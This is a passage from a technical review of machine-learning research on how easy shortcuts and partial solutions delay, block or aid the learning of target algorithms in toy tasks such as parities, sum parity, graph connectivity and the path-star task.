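Edelman and colleagues used two symbols, A and B, in the removal experiment. Let $a$ be the probability that A follows A, and $b$ the probability that A follows B. In the original data, $a$ and $b$ are independent and can take any value from 0 to 1. The experiment replaced these chains with a range of others. At one end of the range, $b$ is within 0.2 of $a$, so the current symbol is of little help in predicting the next one, and the unigram rule is nearly optimal. At the other end, $b$ is within 0.2 of $1-a$, so the two symbols are about equally likely to repeat. Both then occur about equally often in the long run, and counting them is hardly better than guessing.

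Networks trained without a useful unigram signal did well on the original data much sooner, with no long plateau. The paper shows learning curves but doesn't quantify the speed-up, and it claims only that the unigram rule "may delay formation of the final bigram solution".

The caution is justified, because the new data also made the target easier to detect. The current symbol matters to the extent that $a$ and $b$ differ. Their average difference is 1/3 in the original data and about 1/2 when $b$ is close to $1-a$, so the new data had a stronger bigram signal. The change affects both layers of the minimal model. The strong push towards $v_1$ disappears, and all the first-step growth in $W$ goes to the entries that match a symbol with itself, which gives the second layer a cleaner signal too.

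The experiment therefore shows that networks learn the bigram rule sooner from data without a unigram signal, but not how much of the speedup comes from removing the unigram rule. A further control could measure this by keeping $b = 1-a$ but restricting $a$ to values between 1/6 and 5/6, which returns the average difference to 1/3 and leaves the unigram rule useless.

Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous two. These networks went through four stages, with the bigram rule as the third. The removal experiment covered only the unigram rule, so it is unknown whether the bigram stage delays the final rule or helps it form.

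### Parities with a simpler parity as the shortcut

*Complexity Matters* removes the easy solution more cleanly. Each input is a string of bits with values +1 and −1. The core feature is the parity (here the product) of some of the bits, and it always equals the label. The shortcut is the parity of a smaller number of other bits, and it equals the label on a share r of the examples. The remaining bits are irrelevant. A parity's degree is the number of bits in it, which determines how hard it is to learn. A second version replaces both parities with staircase functions, rounded to +1 or −1.

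Setting r to 0.5 turns the shortcut bits into noise. At every value of r, the core bits are uniformly random and determine the label in the same way, so any slowdown at higher r must come from the network's response to the shortcut bits. In Chou and Hoang's sum-parity task, by contrast, changing r also changes which sets of integers appear in the data.

In the main experiments, a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons was trained on 10,000 fresh examples per epoch. The measure was the number of epochs until the network's answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on balanced data (97.5% accuracy). The baseline was the same count at r = 0.5. The counts for parities and staircases come from 30 runs per setting.

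Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. The shortcut's strength, r, made little difference below about 0.8, but above that the number of epochs rose steeply. For parities, the rise began at about 0.9. Even at r = 0.99, where an epoch contains only about 100 counterexamples, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly. So with unlimited fresh data, these shortcuts delay learning but do not block it.

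*Complexity Matters* also derives that, after the network has learned the shortcut, the signal for the core feature is $4r(1-r)$ times what it would be without a shortcut. This is the same factor as in the worked illustration of gradient starvation. If learning time is inversely proportional to the signal, learning takes 1.04 times as long at r = 0.6 and 1.6 times at r = 0.8, but 5.3 times at r = 0.95.

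This formula has no threshold, but its curve is so flat at first that a plot could easily seem to show one. *Complexity Matters* suggests two other causes for the steep rise: the shortcut has the larger gradient at the start of training only if r is high enough, and neurons that have learned a strong shortcut are hard to change. The formula assumes that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing, so it describes only the beginning of core learning. The slowdown shrinks as the network becomes confident in the core feature.

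The network kept the shortcut when it learned the core feature, and its hidden neurons split into two groups. Almost all the neurons that had learned the shortcut kept their largest weights on the shortcut bits, while those that later learned the core feature had not responded to the shortcut early on. A short proof gives a reason for the split. If a neuron's weight on each shortcut bit is larger than its combined weights on all the core bits, the core bits can't switch it on or off, and under the proof's assumptions it gets no gradient towards the core feature. A very small network might therefore have too few neurons left to learn the core feature, although the experiments did not test this.

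Stronger shortcuts survive longer. At high r, the shortcut could still be read from the network's last layer after extended training, even with a penalty on large weights. At about r = 0.6, the network gradually lost the shortcut while learning the core feature.

A shortcut that only delays learning on fresh data can leave a lasting gap in how well a network learns the core feature when it trains repeatedly on a limited data set. With 20,000 parity examples, many runs settled at a low correlation with the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights. In a staircase task with degrees 10 and 14 and 60,000 examples, the final correlation with the core feature was 0.76 without a useful shortcut and 0.56 at r = 0.9.

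A theoretical result for a fixed number of training examples is similar. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained on the product of two bits out of $d$ (the XOR function), with one other bit as the shortcut. They assume that $r$ approaches 1 as $d$ grows, with $1-r$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$. With about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, the network gets almost every counterexample wrong, so by the definitions used here the shortcut blocks learning within that number of examples.

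The network can fail to learn XOR even when each batch contains many counterexamples to the shortcut. The theorem requires batches of more than $d(\log d)^6$ examples, so if $1-r$ is, say, $1/(\log d)^2$, each batch still contains more than $d$ counterexamples. The signal for XOR fades once the network is confident on the examples that fit the shortcut, much as the theory of gradient starvation predicts. The theorem covers only this budget. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when $r$ stays constant as $d$ grows, the network eventually learns XOR, with separate subnetworks for XOR and the shortcut, which it retains, as in *Complexity Matters*.

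In all these tasks the shortcut and the core feature use different bits, so the shortcut can't help in the way staircase theory describes.

### Freezing the weights on irrelevant inputs

A network can also lower its training loss by using inputs unrelated to the label, because in a finite data set such inputs match the labels to some extent by chance. A rule built on these matches is an easy partial solution, but it isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far, because it doesn't predict the labels of new examples.

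Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, studied this case in networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. Of the 3,124 inputs, 80 contain noisy copies of ten hidden signs that determine the label. The rest are irrelevant, with 320 encoding unrelated products of signs and 2,724 containing random noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of ten terms, which are single signs and products of two, three and four signs. On half of the examples, the product of four signs decides the label because the other nine terms nearly cancel. A network that has learned only the easier terms scores 50% on these hard examples.

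Networks trained in the usual way scored 50% after 100 passes through 8,192 training examples, under all twenty optimizer configurations that Zhang and Liu tried. They then froze the weights connecting the irrelevant inputs to the hidden layer at their random starting values. The irrelevant inputs still reached the hidden neurons, but training could no longer change how the hidden layer weighted them. In other runs, they masked the irrelevant inputs (set them to zero) during training, at test time or both. The table gives average accuracy on the hard examples over three runs.

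| Training | Test | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All inputs | 50.2% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Ordinary | Irrelevant inputs masked | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Irrelevant weights frozen | All inputs | 70.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Irrelevant inputs masked | Irrelevant inputs masked | 83.1% | 79.7% | 72.8% |
| Irrelevant inputs masked | All inputs | 77.1% | 70.5% | 70.9% |

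In the second row, masking the irrelevant inputs at test time left accuracy on the hard examples at chance. If ordinary training had produced a working rule for these examples that the irrelevant inputs merely drowned out, masking should have uncovered it. In the last row, networks that had learned without the irrelevant inputs kept most of their advantage when these inputs returned, so noise at test time accounts for only part of the problem. The irrelevant inputs therefore changed which function the network learned, not only how well it could apply a function it had already learned.

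The ordinary network may still have learned something useful about the hard examples. Zhang and Liu point out that its hidden layer might contain information that its output layer doesn't use, and that retraining the output layer might recover it.

There are at least two ways in which the irrelevant inputs could interfere. For one example, the gradient on the weights from the relevant inputs $x_T$ to hidden neuron $i$ is

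$$\delta\, z_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{neuron } i \text{ is active}]\;x_T,$$

where $\delta$ is the remaining error on the example and $z_i$ is the neuron's output weight. If the network fits the example through irrelevant inputs, $\delta$ shrinks, which is gradient starvation with memorization as the competitor. The irrelevant inputs can also change which neurons are active. Zhang and Liu did not determine which route produced the effect.

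Unlike the other removals, freezing keeps the data the same, which is an advantage, but it also cuts the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250. Having fewer trainable weights might by itself reduce overfitting. There is some evidence against this explanation, since freezing only the weights on the 2,724 noise inputs removed 87% of the trainable weights, yet accuracy stayed at chance. Freezing only the weights on the 320 unrelated products did not help either. Perhaps the network can use either group of inputs alone to fit the training examples in the wrong way. A direct test would freeze an equal number of weights chosen without regard to relevance, and Zhang and Liu list this control as a next step.

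They also chose the learning rate and the stopping point separately for each condition. That is unlikely to explain the result, because the frozen networks did better on the hard validation examples at all three learning rates tested. An earlier experiment used eight classes, a single run per optimizer, and the same learning rate and stopping point throughout. With the AdamW optimizer, freezing raised accuracy from 44.7% to 95.1%, while masking at test time gave only 48.4%. SGD with momentum scored 96.9% without any freezing, so the size of the harm depends on the optimizer as well as the data.

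Removing the easy solution did not always help. In a task that mixed shortcuts with irrelevant inputs, masking all but the relevant inputs during training and testing left accuracy on the hard examples between 50.7% and 52.4%. The relevant signal was weaker in this task, and only a quarter of the data were hard examples. Because the networks failed both with and without masking, the effect of the competing inputs remains unknown.

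Zhang and Liu also removed a true shortcut. In this task the label is the majority vote of 17 signs, and one stronger cue agrees with the label on 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The three main optimizers reached between 62% and 67% on the test when the cue was present in training, and about 80% when it was masked. The networks trained with the cue relied on it, getting only 25% to 38% of test examples right when the cue was wrong. But the results don't include a test of these same networks with the cue masked only after training, the check that made the freezing experiment informative. Without that test, we can't tell whether the cue made the networks learn the 17 signs less well, or whether they learned the signs but weighted the cue heavily enough to override them.

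## Toy tasks in which the easy solution helps, or in which model size and data decide

In the sum-parity task of Chou and Hoang, two-layer networks learn the target algorithm more often when the shortcut is strong than when it is useless, while one-layer networks mostly show the opposite pattern. The same shortcut can therefore help or hinder learning, depending on the network.

### Sum parity with the largest integer as the shortcut

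Each network trained for up to 15,000 passes through a fixed training set, with a check every 100 passes. A run succeeded if the network got every test counterexample right in at least one check. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Network | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
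| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

One-layer networks at r = 0.7 and above scored 90% to 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 1% to 20% on counterexamples. The shortcut blocked learning in the one-head version, at least within the budget, since ten of the 30 runs succeeded when the shortcut was useless. Two-layer networks also benefited from a different shortcut, the parity of the first integer. With that shortcut, those with two heads succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs.

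Some runs learned the target algorithm and later lost it. Chou and Hoang repeated the experiment with stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. At r = 0.9, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs learned the target algorithm at some point, but only six kept it, and the other 15 later fell back to nearly the performance of the shortcut.

### Does saturation explain the benefit?

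Chou and Hoang attribute the benefit to saturation, in which the examples that the shortcut gets right have almost no loss left and so barely affect training. The counterexamples still have large losses, so they come to dominate the gradient. On this account, the two rules compete for the same weights in a one-layer network, while a two-layer network has room to learn the target algorithm alongside the shortcut.

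To look for this effect, they computed one gradient on held-out examples that fit the shortcut and another on held-out counterexamples. Early in training, the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions (cosine close to −1) in every setting they tabulate, and in the trapped one-layer networks this did not change. In two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9, the final cosine averaged 0.10 in successful runs and −0.65 in failed ones. At the end of training, the counterexample gradient in these networks was on average 17 times as large as the shortcut gradient, whereas at r = 0.5 the two were about equal.

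The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Let $g_s$ be the average gradient on examples that fit the shortcut and $g_c$ the average gradient on counterexamples. Training follows the weighted sum

$$r\,g_s + (1-r)\,g_c,$$

which is zero when the two gradients are opposite and $g_c$ is $r/(1-r)$ times as large. That factor is 2.3 at r = 0.7 and 9 at r = 0.9. The one-layer, one-head networks ended with ratios of 2.4 and 8.8, and cosines of −0.95 and −0.98. Their counterexamples had large gradients, but only large enough to balance the pull of the more numerous other examples. A ratio near 9 is what one would expect from a network that has settled on the shortcut. The higher average in two-layer networks includes runs that had already succeeded, where both gradients should be small and their ratio means little.

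Saturation also does not explain the failures at r = 0.5. In the earlier calculation, a calibrated shortcut at r = 0.9 leaves 36% of the initial signal for the core feature, while a useless shortcut, as at r = 0.5, leaves all of it. Chou and Hoang suggest that the two gradients stay opposed at balanced ratios, but in their measurements the opposition disappeared in 28 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.5, none of which succeeded. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and leave causal interventions to future work.

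### A low-order signal as the rival explanation

When the shortcut is useless, any four of the five integers give no information about the parity of the sum, as in other parity tasks. The network must also learn which of the 20 possible values are odd, because it receives each value as an arbitrary symbol. At r = 0.9, a single integer predicts the label (a low-order signal), so a network can learn which values are odd by learning the shortcut. It needs the same knowledge to compute the parity of the sum.

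Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. Their score measures how closely an attention head's output follows the parity of the integer it attends to, with a maximum of 0.867. Two-layer, two-head networks at r = 0.9 already scored 0.80 when their attention most strongly favoured large integers, and 0.86 when they reached the target. At r = 0.5, the score was 0.29 at the corresponding point and no higher at the end. Learning which values are odd is not enough by itself, though, because the trapped one-layer networks scored 0.74.

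A version of the task with three possible answers separates the two explanations better. The label is the remainder when the sum is divided by 3, and the cue is the remainder when the first integer is divided by 3. A useless cue now matches the label in a third of the examples. Two-layer, two-head networks never succeeded at r = 0.33, but they succeeded in 90% of runs at r = 0.5 and in 93% at r = 0.15.

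The cue can't cause saturation in either of the successful settings. At r = 0.5, a network that uses only the first integer can be at most 50% confident in any answer, and its loss falls only from 1.10 to 1.04. At r = 0.15, the cue makes one answer unlikely and leaves the other two at about 42.5% each, for a loss of 1.01. Networks could saturate some examples by memorizing them, but they could also do that at r = 0.33. In both successful settings, one integer carries some information about the label.

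The low-order explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could briefly train networks to report the parity of single integers, then switch them to sum parity at r = 0.5. If the networks succeed, the shortcut probably helps by teaching them which values are odd.

### Biased starting rows for Rule 90

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, So, Lee and No (2026) deliberately supplied a low-order signal in another task. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates all at once. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. A six-layer transformer received a row of 20 cells and had to write out the next eight rows. When the starting row is random, one neighbour alone gives no information about the new cell.

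Next, So and colleagues trained networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. They kept the same rule and still tested on uniformly random rows. In a row with 14 ones, if a cell's left neighbour is 1, its right neighbour is also 1 with probability 13/19, and the new cell is then 0. If the left neighbour is 0, the right one is 1 with probability 14/19, and the new cell is then 1. Guessing the opposite of the left neighbour is therefore right 70% of the time in the first update, compared with 50% on the test rows, which makes it a shortcut with r = 0.7.

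With large training sets, the networks trained on biased rows reached 98% accuracy on the unchanged test in substantially fewer updates. The biased rows resemble the test rows less than random rows do, so closer resemblance can't explain the faster learning. But restricting the number of ones changes several properties of the rows, so the single-neighbour signal may not be the only cause.

Low-order signals could also explain why the networks learned some rules more easily than others. Rule 110 produces a 1 for five of the eight possible combinations of a cell and its two neighbours, so even a constant guess beats chance, and the networks learned this rule quickly. Rule 150 computes the parity of all three cells, so knowing any two of them doesn't help predict the output, and the networks rarely learned this rule within the budget.

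### Signals that fade in larger data sets

Random samples contain weak signals of this kind by accident. In a small training set, the left neighbour will agree with the new cell slightly more or less than half the time, and this imbalance shrinks as the set grows. When training sets were already big enough for generalization, So and colleagues found that Rule 90 took more updates to learn as the sets were enlarged. They counted updates of a fixed batch size, so the slowdown doesn't mean that larger sets need more passes through the data.

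To test whether the accidental signals matter, they built two training sets of 2,000 rows with identical targets. In the balanced set, every row was paired with its complement, which swaps zeros and ones. Two neighbours that differ in a row also differ in its complement, so both rows have the same target, and a single neighbour's value gives no information about the first update. On average, networks took longer to reach 98% training accuracy on the balanced set than on the ordinary one. This comparison measures how quickly networks fit the training set, not how well they generalize, and balancing also changed how similar the rows were to each other.

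In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that early fitting can help even if it teaches the network nothing about the task. They trained two-layer networks on the parity of six out of 20 bits, computing each gradient on the whole training set. The networks converged in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, compared with more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible inputs. Training on the small set was still faster when the researchers balanced it so that no single bit predicted the label. Networks also learned faster if they first trained on a small set with random labels and then switched to the real task.

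Their explanation is that the gradient on the first layer scales with the weights in the second, which start small. Chance patterns in a small data set make the second layer's weights grow quickly, whatever the labels are, and the first layer then learns the relevant bits sooner. Choosing better starting scales for the two layers closed the gap on this task. A shortcut also makes weights grow, so part of its benefit in the sum-parity task could come from that growth. A warm-up on random labels before training at r = 0.5 would test this.

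### Why the Boolean experiments found delay instead

The main Boolean experiments in *Complexity Matters* showed only delay. They used fresh examples throughout, while Chou and Hoang reused a fixed set, which makes memorization possible. The set's 16,384 examples cover only 0.5% of the 3.2 million possible inputs, and a network could fit them one by one without learning to add. Chou and Hoang don't report training accuracy, so it is unclear how many of the failed runs at r = 0.5 ended in memorization. When they drew the integers from 0 to 10, leaving 161,051 possible inputs, two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in all ten runs at every r, including 0.5. The stepping stone therefore made a difference only where the target was hard to learn without it.

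More varied data does not always make the target easier to learn in a limited number of training steps. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers on parities for up to 10,000 steps and found that adding unique examples could lower their final accuracy. Training accuracy was also low, so the networks had not trained for long enough. The effect was weaker when the number of steps grew with the data.

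A likely reason for the conflicting results is that the tasks differ in how much the easy rule and the target rule share inputs and intermediate results. The Boolean shortcuts, like the one in the XOR model of LaBonte and Muthukumar, used bits that the target did not need, whereas the largest integer is part of the sum. The difference between fixed and fresh data probably isn't the main reason, because the Boolean shortcuts also did harm on limited data sets.

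### Addition learned from the top digit

If a network builds the target algorithm on top of an earlier partial solution, taking that partial solution away should do harm. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, ran such a test on transformers that learned to add four numbers of up to three digits, as in

$$349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.$$

The transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units, whereas people add from the units column upwards.

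Zhao and colleagues explain this order by how well single input digits predict each digit of the sum. The first digit of one number helps predict the thousands digit, but no single input digit helps predict the lower digits until the network can partly predict the carry. If the hundreds column carries a 1, its total lies between 10 and 19, and a large digit in that column makes a total near 19 more likely than one near 10. Learning the thousands digit therefore makes the hundreds digit learnable, which in turn makes the tens digit learnable.

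In the removal experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Accuracy on most of the lower digits stayed near chance even after hundreds of thousands of steps. The random digits might have harmed training by adding noise, so they also ran a version that kept the correct answers but excluded the thousands digit from the loss. Error rates on the three lower digits stayed around 90%, which is chance.

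In both versions the network wrote its answer backwards, starting with the units, so it predicted the other digits before the thousands digit. The benefit must therefore have come from what it learned while training on the thousands digit. That digit is a correct part of the answer, so learning it is a stepping stone rather than a shortcut.

Partial skills can also interfere with each other. Networks trained to compare two four-digit numbers first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200 they temporarily got worse at pairs that differed only in that digit, apparently because they had begun to answer "equal" when the other three digits matched. Interference can last longer in sorting, where the final networks sometimes combined digits from two inputs into numbers not in the list.

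### Capacity for the target algorithm

Chou and Hoang's results suggest that a network needs spare capacity to get past a shortcut, but the number of layers is a poor measure of that capacity. Deeper networks lost their advantage and did worse than shallower ones when the label had three possible values and the cue came from the largest integer. One-layer, one-head networks succeeded in 50% of runs at r = 0.5, while no two-layer configuration exceeded 27% at any r. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this. The effect of r was more consistent. Two-layer networks did no better with a useless cue than with an informative one on any of the four main tasks.

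Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out the exact capacity for a different task. The network receives a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs, and must determine for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. The target algorithm multiplies matrices. Let $A$ have a 1 wherever two nodes are joined by an edge or identical, and a 0 elsewhere. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ edges connects the two nodes.

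An attention layer compares the rows of its input with each other and uses the results to mix those rows, which amounts to multiplying three copies of the input. One layer can therefore turn a graph's adjacency matrix $A$ into $A^3$, two layers can turn it into $A^9$, and $L$ layers can follow paths of up to $3^L$ edges. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer can solve every graph whose diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$. If all its weights are nonnegative, the transformer fails on some graph of diameter $3^L+1$. Trained networks with two and three layers reached the same limits, even without that restriction.

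The easy solution for deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph is to count each node's edges and answer yes if both have many. This usually works on random graphs. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. It failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although connected nodes in these graphs are at most 9 steps apart, which is within the limit for two layers. It also failed on graphs made of two separate clusters in which each node is joined to all the others in its cluster.

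### Training examples that the target algorithm can fit

Ye and colleagues traced this failure to the training data. In a one-layer network, the weights for matrix multiplication and edge counting both grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, according to their analysis, the mix of training graphs determines which set dominates. Edge counting predicts false connections in graphs with separate parts, so these graphs weaken it. Pairs of connected nodes more than $3^L$ edges apart strengthen it, because the network can't get them right by multiplying matrices.

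With training only on graphs within the limit, edge counting almost vanished from the simplified network's weights, and a standard two-layer transformer generalized to the two chains. The heuristic was still useful on these graphs, because nodes with many edges are more likely to be connected, but the training set no longer included examples that only the heuristic could fit.

A small share of graphs beyond the limit did not harm learning, but training only on graphs that were too easy did. When no training graph had a diameter above 2, one-layer networks, whose limit is 3, learned to handle distances of up to 2 but failed at distance 3. Adding layers without changing the data didn't help the standard transformer either, even though three layers would put every possible 20-node graph within the theoretical limit. Spare capacity is therefore not enough without training data that include enough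 graphs that use the network's full range.

### Diverse data without counterexamples

Counterexamples normally correct a shortcut. In the Boolean experiments, it was enough for them to make up 1% of the data when fresh data was unlimited, and in the graph task, the disconnected graphs corrected the shortcut. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) found that networks can avoid a shortcut even when it is right on every training example.

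Each sequence in their task contains a trigger symbol twice, and the network must predict the symbol that followed it the first time. The target algorithm is again an induction head, which here finds the earlier trigger and copies the next symbol. In every training sequence, the same number of filler symbols, $\ell$, comes before the first trigger and between the first answer and the second trigger. The answer is at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$, so the network can find the answer from position alone. In the test sequences, the two stretches of filler have different lengths, so this positional shortcut fails.

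If $\ell$ is the same in every sequence, the shortcut requires only one link between two positions. If $\ell$ varies, it requires a separate link for each length, and only sequences of that length strengthen it. The induction head uses the same link every time. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance by

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with filler length $\ell$. R is 1 when there is a single length and about 0.27 when the lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common.

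They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer generalizes if R is below a threshold and fails on some test sequences if R is above a second, somewhat higher threshold. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger symbols, because each trigger provides only part of the signal for the induction head. The proof assumes a single large gradient step on each of two weight matrices and an input that already includes the identity of the previous symbol. Three-layer transformers trained in the usual way also generalized better when the lengths were more varied, though the transition was less sharp.

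Variety helps here by making the shortcut harder to learn. It might not help a network that has already learned the positional link for every length, because such a network makes no training errors that could lead it to learn the induction head.

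## A graph task in which the easy solution uses up the training signal

When a network has to write an answer in several parts, an easy rule can produce all but one of them and leave the network unable to learn the remaining one. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the path-star task to show how this can happen to language models, which learn to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it.

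### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a centre from which several arms of equal length lead outwards. The network receives a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the centre and a goal, which is the last node of one of the arms. It must write out the arm that ends at the goal. Here is a small case with two arms of four nodes each, counting the centre:

- Arms: 12 → 47 → 5 → 80 and 12 → 33 → 91 → 26
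- Input: 5→80, 12→33, 91→26, 47→5, 12→47, 33→91; centre 12; goal 26
- Answer: 12, 33, 91, 26

The arm is easy to find by working backwards from 26. The only edge into 26 comes from 91, and the only edge into 91 comes from 33, which is next to the centre. Going forwards, the only difficult choice is the first node after the centre, because 12 has edges to both 33 and 47. Every graph has new random node numbers, so the network needs a general method.

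Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which means that when the network learns to predict a node, its input includes the correct earlier nodes rather than its own predictions. When it has to predict 91, its input is the edge list followed by 12 and 33, so it can find the edge that starts at 33 and copy the other end. An induction head, the circuit from the Markov-chain task, can do this. The copying rule gives the right answer for every node after the first without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

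If the network had to work out 91 from the goal, it would learn a step it also needs to find 33. Copying lets it produce 91 without learning that step. Once the network copies reliably, the later nodes produce almost no error, and only the error on the first node still trains it to plan.

### Why the first node is hard to learn alone

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains that to predict the first node, the network must find the goal in the graph, identify the arm it is on, and trace the edges back to the centre. One wrong step leads to an unrelated node, so a partly correct method does no better than guessing.

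Bachmann and Nagarajan turn this into a proposition about search. Suppose that the target algorithm chains $l$ steps, and that training has to find each step in a set $\mathcal{C}$ of candidates. Suppose also that changing any one step completely changes each of the first $k$ tokens of the answer. Learning from those $k$ tokens alone then takes time of order at least

$$|\mathcal{C}|^{\,l}.$$

With ten candidates at each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only the right one lowers the loss. Parities are hard to learn for the same reason.

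Bachmann and Nagarajan argue for the proposition informally rather than proving it, and they list exceptions. The search is short if the arms are short, or if the network has already learned the steps in earlier training. If the graph is small and there is enough data, the network can memorize the possible arrangements instead of learning to find paths. A network biased towards repeating one step needs to try only $|\mathcal{C}|$ candidates, which is ten in the example. The path-star task does repeat a single step, so the exponential bound holds there only if training has no such bias, which has to be tested by experiment.

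### What the networks learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each network on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. They used GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, and two smaller networks trained from scratch, a transformer and the recurrent model Mamba. Some runs lasted up to 500 passes through the data, in case the networks generalized late. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large in percent. Arm lengths include the centre.

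| What the network learned or did | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path, with teacher forcing | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Copying test on the same network | 99.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Whole path, without a teacher | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Reversed path, with teacher forcing | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
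| First node only | 50.2 | 50.4 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 4.5 |

Under ordinary training, accuracy on graphs with d arms was close to 1/d, as if the network picked an arm at random and followed it. In the copying test, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node and confirmed that the network then followed that arm to the end. Graphs with 20 arms were an exception, because the networks struggled even to fit the training data.

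Training without a teacher replaces the correct earlier nodes with a dummy token, so the network cannot copy from them and must work out every node from the graph. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs. On graphs with five arms of five nodes each, it became accurate on the later nodes first, as expected if it learned to work backwards from the goal. But this training is often too hard. The small transformer succeeded only on graphs with two arms of five nodes each, and Mamba solved none of the graphs.

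Copying is the correct method when the path is reversed, because only one edge leads back from each node. The smaller networks also learned this version almost perfectly on graphs with up to ten arms.

The last row of the table is close to an experiment that removes copying. When the first node is the only target, the network has no later nodes to copy, yet it stays at chance. So the first node is hard to learn even when copying is impossible. Training without a teacher also prevents copying, but it keeps the later nodes as targets, and it often works. This suggests that the network needs the training signal from the later nodes to learn the first.

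Preventing copying also helped in three-digit addition. A small transformer learned from fewer examples without teacher forcing than with it, though writing the digits in reverse order helped more.

### Excess supervision

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) replicated the failure in small decoder-only transformers, in which each position can use only the positions before it. None of 11 runs succeeded for any number of arms from two to five, whether the network had to output the whole arm or only the first node. Yet Frydenlund proved that a decoder-only transformer can represent a solution. A larger encoder-only transformer, in which every position can use every other, learned the task in 91% to 100% of runs. It was trained to fill in randomly hidden nodes, using data that paired each graph with more than one goal.

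Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways to train decoder-only transformers on the task. The networks had eight layers and saw up to 100 million freshly generated graphs. Ordinary training still failed in every run. These four changes worked at least some of the time:

- **Hidden nodes:** blanks replace some of the correct earlier nodes, so the network sometimes has to look further than one edge.
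- **Ranking:** an extra loss makes the network rank all the remaining nodes of the arm in order, ahead of the nodes in other arms.
- **Branching arms:** most training graphs have arms that branch, while the test graphs do not.
- **Varied goals:** in training, the goal can be any node on the arm after the centre.

The table shows the share of runs, usually five per setting, that exceeded 95% accuracy.

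| Training | 2 arms of 5 | 5 arms of 5 | 3 arms of 7 | 5 arms of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden nodes (in stretches) | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Ranking | 100% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Branching arms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Varied goals | 100% | 40% | 80% | 40% |

Varied goals are the most informative case because they leave copying fully available, since the network still sees each correct node before it predicts the next. The difficulty of the first node now varies. In the example above, the first node is always 33, but a goal of 33 requires no backward step, a goal of 91 requires one and a goal of 26 requires two. A network that can take one step back has less to learn before it can take two. These easier cases play the same role as the intermediate terms in a staircase function. Training on arms of mixed lengths, from two to five nodes, has a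 similar effect and succeeded in every run, though the test used the same mix of lengths.

Frydenlund concludes that the network needs training targets that break the task into smaller versions of itself, and that preventing copying is unnecessary. In this account, the original set-up fails because it gives the network too much supervision. Revealing the correct earlier nodes turns most of the targets into a separate, trivial task.

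Bachmann and Nagarajan agree with Frydenlund that the later nodes stop helping the network learn to plan, but they disagree about how far the problem extends. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it also affects tasks such as writing a story whose ending must be planned in advance. Frydenlund considers this unlikely, since small changes to the training make the path-star task learnable. Neither side tested stories, and the success of these changes depends heavily on the set-up. Ranking worked best on long arms, but with five arms of 12 nodes, none of the five runs reached 95%, although all did better than chance. Varied goals succeeded in 16 of 20 runs in the new set-up, but in only three of 20 in a set-up closer to the original, with a fixed data set, more possible node numbers and the question placed after the graph.

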